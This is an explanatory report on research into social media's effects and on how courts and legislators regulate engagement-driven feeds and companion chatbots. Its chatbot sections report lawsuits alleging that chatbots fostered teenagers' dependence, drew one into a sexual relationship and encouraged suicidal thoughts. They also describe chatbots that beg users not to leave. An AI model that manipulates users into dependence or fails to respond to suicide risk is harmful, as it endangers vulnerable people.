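Someone who quits Instagram on her own still has friends who plan parties there and look at their phones over dinner. She misses out, and her friends have no more time for her than before. If everyone quit, they would have to make plans some other way, and she might see more of them. An experiment in which scattered individuals quit may therefore understate the benefit of everyone quitting. It could also overstate the benefit, because someone who quits alone can still hear news from friends who stayed, which nobody could do if the platform were gone. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects could differ from their results if many people quit at once. Bans for whole age groups, such as Australia's, may eventually provide a better test.

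Facebook's early history offers a test in the opposite direction. It opened to US colleges one after another from 2004, so some students had it while similar students elsewhere were still waiting. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates of its arrival with surveys of student health and calculated:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still without it)

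Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected all students, such as a growing willingness to report depression. The method assumes that the two groups of colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way. Because it compares whole colleges, its estimate also includes any effect on students who never joined.

After Facebook arrived, depression among students rose by 9 percent and generalized anxiety disorder by 12 percent, according to *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022). These are relative increases, so if 25 of every 100 students had been depressed before, a 9 percent rise would make it about 27. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had affected their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavorably with others.

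*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook in 2004 and 2005 had profiles and lists of friends, but not yet a feed of content or general photo sharing. The study supports the claim that social media can harm a whole community, but it can't support the claim that engagement-based ranking is to blame, because there was no feed to rank. A modern feed might do more harm or less.

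### Would users pay to be rid of it?

People often describe something like a collective trap, saying that they use an app only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether US college students would back this up with money. In the summer of 2023, the researchers put three choices to students who used TikTok or Instagram, each covering four weeks:

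1. How much would you need to deactivate your account while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate for pay?
3. Would you rather that all participating students, including you, deactivated or that everyone stayed? How much would you give up, or need to receive, for everyone to leave?

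The first two questions used a rule that gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw a random payment, and a student selected for the study would receive it if she had said she would accept less. Asking for more than she needed wouldn't raise the payment and might make her miss a deal she would have liked. The third question used a similar rule, with one randomly chosen student deciding for everyone.

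| Situation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have also had an offer to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A standard economic study would stop at the first row and conclude that TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But that figure compares using TikTok with being left out of it. Call the value of using TikTok U and the value of being without it while others use it N, and set the value of a campus where nobody uses it to zero. Then

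payment to leave alone = U − N = $55

value of TikTok's existence = U = −$24

so N = −$24 − $55 = −$79. On average, using TikTok leaves a student $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it, but being left out would leave her $79 worse off. She keeps using it because that is the smaller loss. The same calculation for Instagram puts being left out at −$53. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for others to give it up, which suggests that the cost of being left out is real.

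Even a student with perfect self-control and foresight could be caught in this trap, so it differs from the 31 percent of use that Allcott and colleagues attributed to self-control problems.

The second row suggests that an agreement among students to quit might not last. Even with many others gone, the average student would still have wanted almost $40 to stay away, so each would be tempted to return. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few with access, or might like the content but not the socializing.

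About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, but many others valued the platforms. The median Instagram user valued having it around at $10, so the negative average for Instagram comes from a minority who strongly disliked it.

No campus deactivated together, because the researchers had promised to do this only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. Students in the Instagram part of the study thought, on average, that a collective deactivation had a 45 percent chance of happening, so they had some reason to take the question seriously. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

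The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students just disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. Students put a clearly positive value on everyone keeping their maps. But when asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users for Instagram, even though TikTok had looked like the worse trap in the payment choices. The evidence for a trap is strong, but the exact dollar values are less reliable.

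*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that fear of missing out is the main reason people in the trap give for staying. Among these users, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok cite it. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the idea because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups of people to take breaks from social media together.

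A related trap may affect what people post. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that users who want approval may post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. When enough of them do, their real opinion disappears from the platform, and they end up worse off than if everyone had posted sincerely.

### Can one company hold back?

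Suppose a company makes its feed less gripping and people spend ten fewer minutes a day on it. If they behave like the people who left Facebook, they would spend about seven and a half of those minutes on other apps and only two and a half offline. The company would lose advertising revenue, and its competitors would gain some of it. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that competition pushes companies toward more tempting products. However, people who leave an app entirely may not behave like people who find it slightly duller.

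Companies have some room to hold back. In late 2017, Facebook accepted a loss of about 50 million hours of use a day from changes such as showing fewer viral videos, and it remained dominant. A company might also win customers by offering a calmer product, but in a collective trap it has to persuade whole groups of friends to switch, because someone who switches alone is still left out.

The trap also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that doing so can increase demand even if the product doesn't improve. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from reading full threads, though both companies may have other reasons, such as making their data harder to copy. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that breaking up large platforms would necessarily help, since several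 smaller platforms could each create a fear of missing out.

### Has social media caused the rise in teenage distress?

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media replaced play and time with friends in the early 2010s, and that teenagers' rates of depression and anxiety rose as a result, especially among girls. He thinks much of the harm is collective, because a teenager who stays offline still loses time with friends who are on their phones.

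Haidt's critics include the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Odgers argued in a review of Haidt's book that most of the research shows only correlations, and that young people who already have problems may turn to social media. Haidt and his collaborators replied that averaging over all technology and both sexes hides stronger links between social media and girls' mental health.

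The critics don't claim that social media is harmless. In later work on UK data, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction the following year among girls aged around 11 to 13 and boys aged around 14 to 15.

Much of the disagreement is about whether comparing individuals can reveal the harm. Suppose a school's social life moves online and every student becomes half a point less happy on a ten-point scale, whether they post daily or never. Comparing heavy and light users would show no difference. If Haidt is right about collective harm, weak correlations are therefore poor evidence against him. They don't support his claim either, so he needs studies of whole communities, such as the one on Facebook's arrival at colleges.

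Strong correlations can also be misleading. *Reducing Social Media Use May Help Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (Shroff, 2026) reports that students who used social media several times a day were at higher risk of sadness and hopelessness. But when Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from those of their experiment in unpredictable directions. Such methods could therefore exaggerate the harm in one study and hide it in another.

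Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD. In the experiment, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of people that age by about 17 percent of that amount. This doesn't mean Instagram caused 17 percent of the decline, since five extra weeks away from one app is very different from growing up with several.

Recent reviews have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. For a 2025 consensus statement led by Valerio Capraro, more than 120 researchers considered 26 claims about phones, social media and adolescents. Nearly all who rated the conclusions agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use was associated with attention problems. They considered the evidence on age limits and school phone bans preliminary.

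Haidt published "Seven Lines of Evidence Against Social Media" in spring 2026, citing the recent verdicts against Meta among other developments. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) rejected his case, citing new Pew survey results. The verdicts are weak evidence because a jury that finds a company liable for harming one person hasn't determined why distress rose across a generation. The evidence that social media harms some teenagers is considerably stronger than the evidence that it caused most of the rise in distress.

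Many teenagers also say they benefit. Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) found that they use these apps largely for fun and connection. DIGIT reports that 91 percent of UK children aged 8 to 17 say they are happy with what they do online. But in a European survey of 13- to 18-year-olds (described in Doros, *Napi hat-tíz órát is a képernyő előtt töltenek az európai tinédzserek*), more than 40 percent thought they spent too much time online. These answers are compatible, since people can enjoy something and still want less of it.

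### Chatbots

Almost no comparable evidence exists for chatbots. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a survey in which 86 percent of Americans aged 9 to 17 used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. Among the daily users, 42 percent said they would find it hard to stay away. Common Sense Media found that 65 percent of young people used AI in their free time, but only 11 percent of the teenagers among them enjoyed it "a lot." That might be a sign of wanting without liking, or they might have used AI for dull tasks.

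These surveys measure use and attitudes, not effects on a population. ChatGPT became available across whole countries at once, so researchers can't easily compare places that had it with similar places that didn't, as they could with Facebook. Zhao and colleagues' trial showed what happened when individuals gave up AI assistants while their friends and coworkers kept using them.

The collective trap may also matter less for companion chatbots. A student without Instagram can miss a party her friends arranged there, but she doesn't miss an event like that when a classmate talks privately to a chatbot. She could still lose out if time spent with chatbots left her classmates with less time for her, but nobody has yet measured whether that is happening.

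## What have courts and legislators demanded of social media feeds?

Governments have responded to highly engaging feeds in four main ways. Courts make companies pay for harm, which makes harmful designs less profitable. Legislators regulate the design of feeds, set a minimum age for accounts, or limit how long children can spend on social media. Almost all of these measures protect only minors, and most are so new that there is little evidence about their effects.

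### Suing over the design of a feed

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the companies appealed. The jury had to decide whether the platforms had harmed one person, not whether social media addiction is a medical disorder.

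$6 million is trivial for companies this large, but the case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that individuals and school districts have brought thousands of such claims. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion.

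The main legal obstacle to these cases is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos usually can't sue the platform for carrying them. Plaintiffs therefore sue over features the company built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, much as they might sue a carmaker over faulty brakes.

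Critics reply that nobody can separate the design from the posts, because infinite scroll wouldn't hold anyone's attention if the posts were dull. This is a good objection to lawsuits over ranking, since a ranking formula works by picking some posts over others. It is weaker against lawsuits over autoplay or a notification at 2 a.m., because a company could remove either one without removing or reordering any posts.

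New Mexico won much more than the Los Angeles plaintiff. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won $375 million in a child safety case against Meta, according to techyes' *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok* (2026). In August, a court there ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people. But much of the case concerned sexual exploitation and Meta's public statements about safety, so these sums are not an estimate of the harm from addictive design.

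Damages also leave a company free to decide what to change. It can remove the feature that harmed someone, or keep it and pay the occasional verdict. Torrez therefore asked the court to order specific changes as well. Meta said his requests were so infeasible that it might have to leave the state.

### What Meta agreed to

In the largest case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026, and the company settled less than ten days later without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the deal, which is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas reached a separate deal for more than $1 billion.

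The main deal is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce. A federal judge approved it on August 26 for 27 of the states, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). PPC Land reports that no state receives its first guaranteed payment until a court has entered that state's judgment.

The agreement sets a default limit for teenagers of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and bars them from both between midnight and 6 a.m. PBS reports that the daily limit is a "hard cap," so teenagers can't dismiss it as they could a reminder. Fortune (2026) also lists muted notifications during the school day, hidden like counts and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also describes prompts to take a break and a requirement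 that Meta learn to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart within a year.

The agreement does much less about the feed itself. Meta has to offer a chronological feed without personalization, but teenagers have to opt in. Turning off autoplay is also optional, as EPIC notes. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the agreement doesn't address infinite scroll. Meta can therefore keep showing most teenagers a feed ranked for engagement during the two hours.

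The two-hour limit will mainly affect heavy users. American teenagers average more than two hours a day on social media, but they divide that time among several apps. Someone who spends 70 minutes a day on Instagram and 98 on TikTok would never reach Meta's limit. Most teenagers may therefore notice little change. That may be reasonable, since heavy users probably have the most to gain from a limit.

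Teenagers who do reach the limit can switch to another app, as people did when Allcott and colleagues paid them to leave Instagram. Meta made a similar point in an open letter asking YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same rules, arguing that the protections would work only if other companies joined in.

Meta (2026) told investors that it will also pay the states about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and pay a matching amount. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the rivals that have to accept similar obligations. If the rivals follow, Meta will tighten its own daily limit and extend the night block. The guaranteed payments come to about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

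AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that some critics call this arrangement "regulatory capture via litigation." Meta benefits if the states impose the same obligations on its competitors. But a common rule also keeps a company from losing users to competitors when it makes its feed less gripping, so the states might have sought one even if Meta had opposed it.

Other clauses reflect how much the parties worried about competition. Meta's terms loosen to match if a state later settles comparable claims with a rival on easier terms. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, the others get them within 30 days. The industry-wide condition could also lapse if a new app reaches 5 million teenage users who spend at least half an hour a day on it for four straight months. An app that attracted teenagers by having no limits could therefore undo some of the limits on other apps.

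An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't otherwise binding. The audits last five years and Meta's obligations last ten, so there may be no outside check on Meta's compliance in the final five years.

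Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, which would prevent parents from judging the results themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who testified at the trial, wants the company to be required to show an independently measured reduction in harm. His proposal addresses a gap in the audits, since an auditor can confirm that Instagram locks teenagers out at midnight without learning whether they go to sleep.

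### Is a personalized feed speech?

California's legislature regulated ranking more directly with the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), which bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on their past behavior unless a parent consents. The law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day and requires platforms to assess users' ages by 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*).

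Meta (2025) challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. In its complaint, Meta stresses that billions of people use its services to share ideas, and that the law itself describes such sites as an important tool for communication. TikTok and YouTube brought similar challenges. The companies relied on the 2024 case Moody v. NetChoice, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about what to allow as protected expression.

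On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the main provisions while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. He agreed that a ban on posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment, but he called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." By his reasoning, a platform recommends cat videos because software predicts that someone will watch them, not because anyone at the company has judged cats to be good.

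The company decides how much each response counts, so comparing a feed to a mirror of users' interests isn't quite right. Facebook, for example, chose to make an emoji reaction worth five likes. A feed also reflects what people do, which isn't always what they want. There would be less reason to regulate a feed that faithfully reflected people's interests.

Davila's conclusion may still be correct. A casino chooses how often its slot machines pay out, but few people would call the payout rate a message. Similarly, a company can choose the weights in a ranking formula without expressing an opinion. The question is harder when a platform adjusts its ranking to favor material it considers valuable, such as reliable news, because those adjustments look more like editing.

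Arguing that a feed is the company's own speech can also weaken the company's protection from liability under Section 230, which covers only what other people say. In 2024, a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had seen a "blackout challenge" video on TikTok. It ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them.

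In 2025 an appeals court blocked, on First Amendment grounds, a provision of SB 976 that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta has now agreed to hide them, which supports one of the criticisms AEI lists, that the states obtained changes by settlement that no legislature could impose. This doesn't make the settlement improper, because defendants often agree to more than a statute could require. But a state may not be able to impose the same rule on TikTok if TikTok refuses to settle.

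New York's SAFE for Kids Act is similar to California's law. According to a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it requires a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor an algorithmic feed, while the Meta settlement only gives teenagers the option of a chronological one. A fourteen-year-old who never opens the settings menu would therefore start with an unpersonalized feed in New York but a personalized one under the settlement.

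### Off by default, or an off switch?

Europe's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022 and now in force, is broader. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for users of any age. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's personalized recommendations, and considered the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and add effective breaks, including at night.

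TikTok rejected the finding. Because the finding is preliminary, the company can respond to it and doesn't have to change anything unless the Commission confirms it or accepts commitments from TikTok. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. In July, the EU also called for a youth version of social media without these features, according to South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026).

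The Commission has since proposed two laws: the EU KIDS Act, proposed on September 17, which covers minors, and the Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, which covers consumers of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree before either becomes law.

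The proposed EU KIDS Act would bar platforms from offering accounts to children under 13 and set 15 as the minimum age for an ordinary account. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, explains that 13- and 14-year-olds could use "mini accounts" created by a parent, which would limit their contacts and stop after an hour a day. Younger children could watch only child-friendly videos, through a tool that a parent controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports that fines could reach 6 percent of revenue.

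The Digital Fairness Act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive predates the attention economy (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 10 of the proposal forbids interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a blacklist bans ten specific practices, such as fake notifications. Minors could no longer buy loot boxes, which are packages of random items in games (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which gives companies little time to redesign their products (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

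Consumer law mostly protects people's decisions to buy things, but the proposal also counts a decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision," as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A regulator could therefore act against a company that manipulated someone into watching a feed for another hour, even if she never spent any money.

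Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app many days in a row) and some interactions with AI. It recognizes that these features can encourage compulsive use, but mostly just requires companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

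The measures differ most in how much they leave to users and parents.

| Measure | What companies may not do | What changes without anyone choosing it | What users or parents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta settlement (US teenagers) | Offer certain cosmetic filters; allow access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Two-hour daily limit; hidden like counts | Whether to use a chronological feed or turn off autoplay |
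| SB 976 (minors in California) | Personalize a feed without a parent's consent | No personalization; one-hour limit on the default feed | Whether to consent to a personalized feed |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Give accounts to children under 13, or ordinary accounts to those under 15 | One-hour limit and fewer contacts on mini accounts | Whether to create a mini account |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Use deceptive or manipulative interfaces; sell loot boxes to minors | Virtual currencies off for minors in games aimed at or known to attract them | Whether to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks |

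Few people use optional settings. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022. Internal TikTok documents that became public in a lawsuit in 2024 showed that a 60-minute reminder for teenagers reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said the Meta settlement relies too much on parents to police their children.

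However, a setting can work if the company shows it to people. Most adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set themselves meaningful time limits after a survey had guided them through the process. An off switch might therefore have much more effect if an app offers it to every new user than if it is three menus down. The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist would also help by banning repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, so someone who turned off autoplay wouldn't have to refuse it again every week.

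Domínguez de Olazábal, of the advocacy group European Digital Rights, fears that the switches will resemble cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that companies cited the annoyance to argue against privacy law. She also worries that a company could defend a manipulative feature by pointing to its off switch. She notes that 58 percent of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out people who opposed EU action, so it doesn't show what the whole public prefers.

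Her case for changing the default is still persuasive, because either default leaves the final choice to the user. Suppose 40 of every 100 users would prefer a feed without autoplay, but only 5 of those 40 would look for the setting. If autoplay starts on, 35 people get something they don't want. If it starts off, the other 60 have to turn it on. The company has every reason to make that easy, but people who want less autoplay can't count on the same help.

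This matters especially for adults. The KIDS Act, SB 976 and the Meta settlement leave them out, and the Digital Fairness Act would mainly give them an off switch. Adults have a stronger claim than children to decide how to spend an evening, which is a good reason not to impose a time limit on them. Lawmakers still have reason to consider them, since the people in Allcott and colleagues' study of self-control problems were adults. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of lost time.

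The EU already goes further for children, at least on paper. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the EU's existing guidance is that platforms should turn off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for minors, and give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave. Together, these changes would alter the proxy the feed optimizes as well as the amount of time children spend on it.

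### Keeping children off

Australia went further than limiting children's use. Since December 10, 2025, it has required large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from having an account. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Children can still watch YouTube without logging in.

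By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. That is nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The total doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because some had several accounts or had already abandoned the ones they lost, and others could open a new account with a false age.

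Finding out whether the children are better off will take longer. Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But they share classrooms and friends. If fifteen-year-olds start making plans in person, sixteen-year-olds may benefit too, and the comparison would miss part of the effect. Comparing Australia with other countries would capture such group effects, but it would also pick up the effects of other changes in Australia that year.

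An age limit has one clear advantage over asking individuals to quit. Whole groups of friends lose their accounts together, so it could free them from a collective trap. This works only if most of them comply. Bursztyn and colleagues' estimates for college students allow a rough calculation. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user lost $24 by using it and would have lost $79 by being left out. Suppose that the cost of being left out is proportional to the share of classmates, s, who keep using the app:

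cost to a student who complies = $79 × s

Complying leaves her better off than before the ban only if 79s is less than 24, meaning that fewer than about 30 percent of her classmates evade it. For Instagram, the corresponding figures were $6 and $53, so the limit is about 11 percent. These numbers come from older students considering a four-week break, and the cost may not rise in proportion to the share of classmates who evade the ban. Still, they suggest that a ban some children evade could hurt those who obey it.

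Other governments haven't waited for the results. Smalley lists Spain, France, China, Turkey and the UK among the countries that have adopted similar restrictions or plan to. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the UK has announced a ban for children under 16. If these countries choose different ages and starting dates, researchers will be able to make better comparisons than they could with Australia alone.

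All of these rules depend on knowing who is a child, and a platform can't identify children without assessing adults too. AEI mentions the concern that better age checks could threaten privacy and anonymity. A platform can ask users for an identity document, estimate their age from a photo of their face, or infer it from how they use the app. The first two methods collect sensitive information, and someone who posts anonymously about their employer or their sexuality may not trust the platform with it. The third requires no new documents but gives the company another reason to study its users' behavior.

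Age checks also make mistakes, mostly near the cutoff. New York's rules require certification that a method wrongly identifies as adults no more than 2 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8 percent of 16-year-olds and 15 percent of 17-year-olds. A stricter method would catch more minors, but it would also require more young adults to prove their age. With a limit at 16, the same problem arises for 15-year-olds, who are less likely to have a driver's license or another document proving their age.

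### Limiting time

China has the longest record of limiting minors' time, though mainly for online games. In 2019 the government limited players under 18 to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Game companies must check players' identities against a national system, which makes these rules much stricter than a setting in an app.

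The companies' own figures suggest a large effect. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. But Tencent could count only the accounts it knew belonged to minors, so it would have recorded a child's play on a grandparent's account as an adult's.

David Zendle and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2023 study by looking at play on all accounts, whatever age their owners gave. Their records came from Unity, whose software runs many games, and covered billions of hours of play in China before and after the 2019 rules. They found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Individual accounts were slightly more likely to show heavy play afterward.

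The study's records didn't identify which players were minors. If minors accounted for about 6 percent of playing time, as they did at Tencent, even a rule that halved their play would reduce the total by only about 3 percent. Other changes in the market could easily hide a drop that small. The study also covered only one part of the industry and only the milder 2019 rules. It gives us good reason to doubt that those rules transformed gaming in China, but it can't show how they affected minors.

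South Korea tried a night block much like Meta's. From 2011, its "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Researchers who evaluated the law found that it increased teenagers' sleep by only about a minute and a half a night, and the government abolished the law after ten years. It applied to computer games but exempted most phone games, just as more teenagers were getting smartphones. Meta's night block leaves a similar gap as long as teenagers can switch from Instagram to TikTok at midnight.

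## How are companion chatbots being regulated?

The first laws on companion chatbots followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Those laws mainly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to respond when a user mentions suicide. Newer laws also restrict designs that encourage dependence, though in the United States only for minors.

### Character.AI, from lawsuits to auction

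In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. Other families sued too, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado. The companies agreed to settle several of these cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the deaths.

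In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It then offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or license, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

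Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject Character.AI's sale of user chats. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports their estimate that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The records link each chat to a user's profile and include risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general also pointed out that the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The opening offer, $10 million from a company formed a day before the bid, set no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

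Jones notes that the company planned the auction for December 1. Its promise not to sell data covered adults as well as minors, so excluding minors' chats from a sale would not fully answer the states' objection. The chat logs are valuable partly because they record which replies kept people talking, so a buyer could use them to train a more engaging chatbot.

### Could a chatbot's warmth be a product defect?

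In May 2025, before Garcia's case settled, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects, such as a failure to check ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

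Warmth is hard to place under Conway's distinction. A chatbot expresses warmth in words, which makes it look like speech, but developers can also adjust it, as Kirk and colleagues did with their steering vector. In many states, a plaintiff alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. Their trials would help show that a cooler chatbot is a reasonable alternative, because people found the cooler chatbots just as helpful. But the trials would also help the company, because the warm chatbots didn't worsen people's emotional health on average. The plaintiff would have to prove that warmth harmed a particular person.

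Cases would be stronger if they targeted narrower features. A chatbot that begs a user not to leave could simply say goodbye instead, as at least one companion app already does. Continuing a role-play after a user mentions suicide is similarly easy to identify and change.

General-purpose assistants raise the same questions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the design of GPT-4o had fostered his dependence on it and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. Such laws generally let a state challenge a deceptive practice without proving that it caused a particular death.

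### California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. This probably includes assistants such as ChatGPT, which matters because most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant. Under the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies must:

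- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

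SB 243 doesn't mention engagement as a training goal. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed these provisions and a requirement for independent audits. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the result "basically a Nothing Burger," as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it might keep minors from using chatbots at all, according to Newsday (2025).

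A year later he signed Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine. From July 2027, it will require default settings that limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day with each company's chatbots, and that turn off push notifications and most long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from simulating romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The law also forbids selling children's chatbot data, but it comes too late to affect the Character.AI auction.

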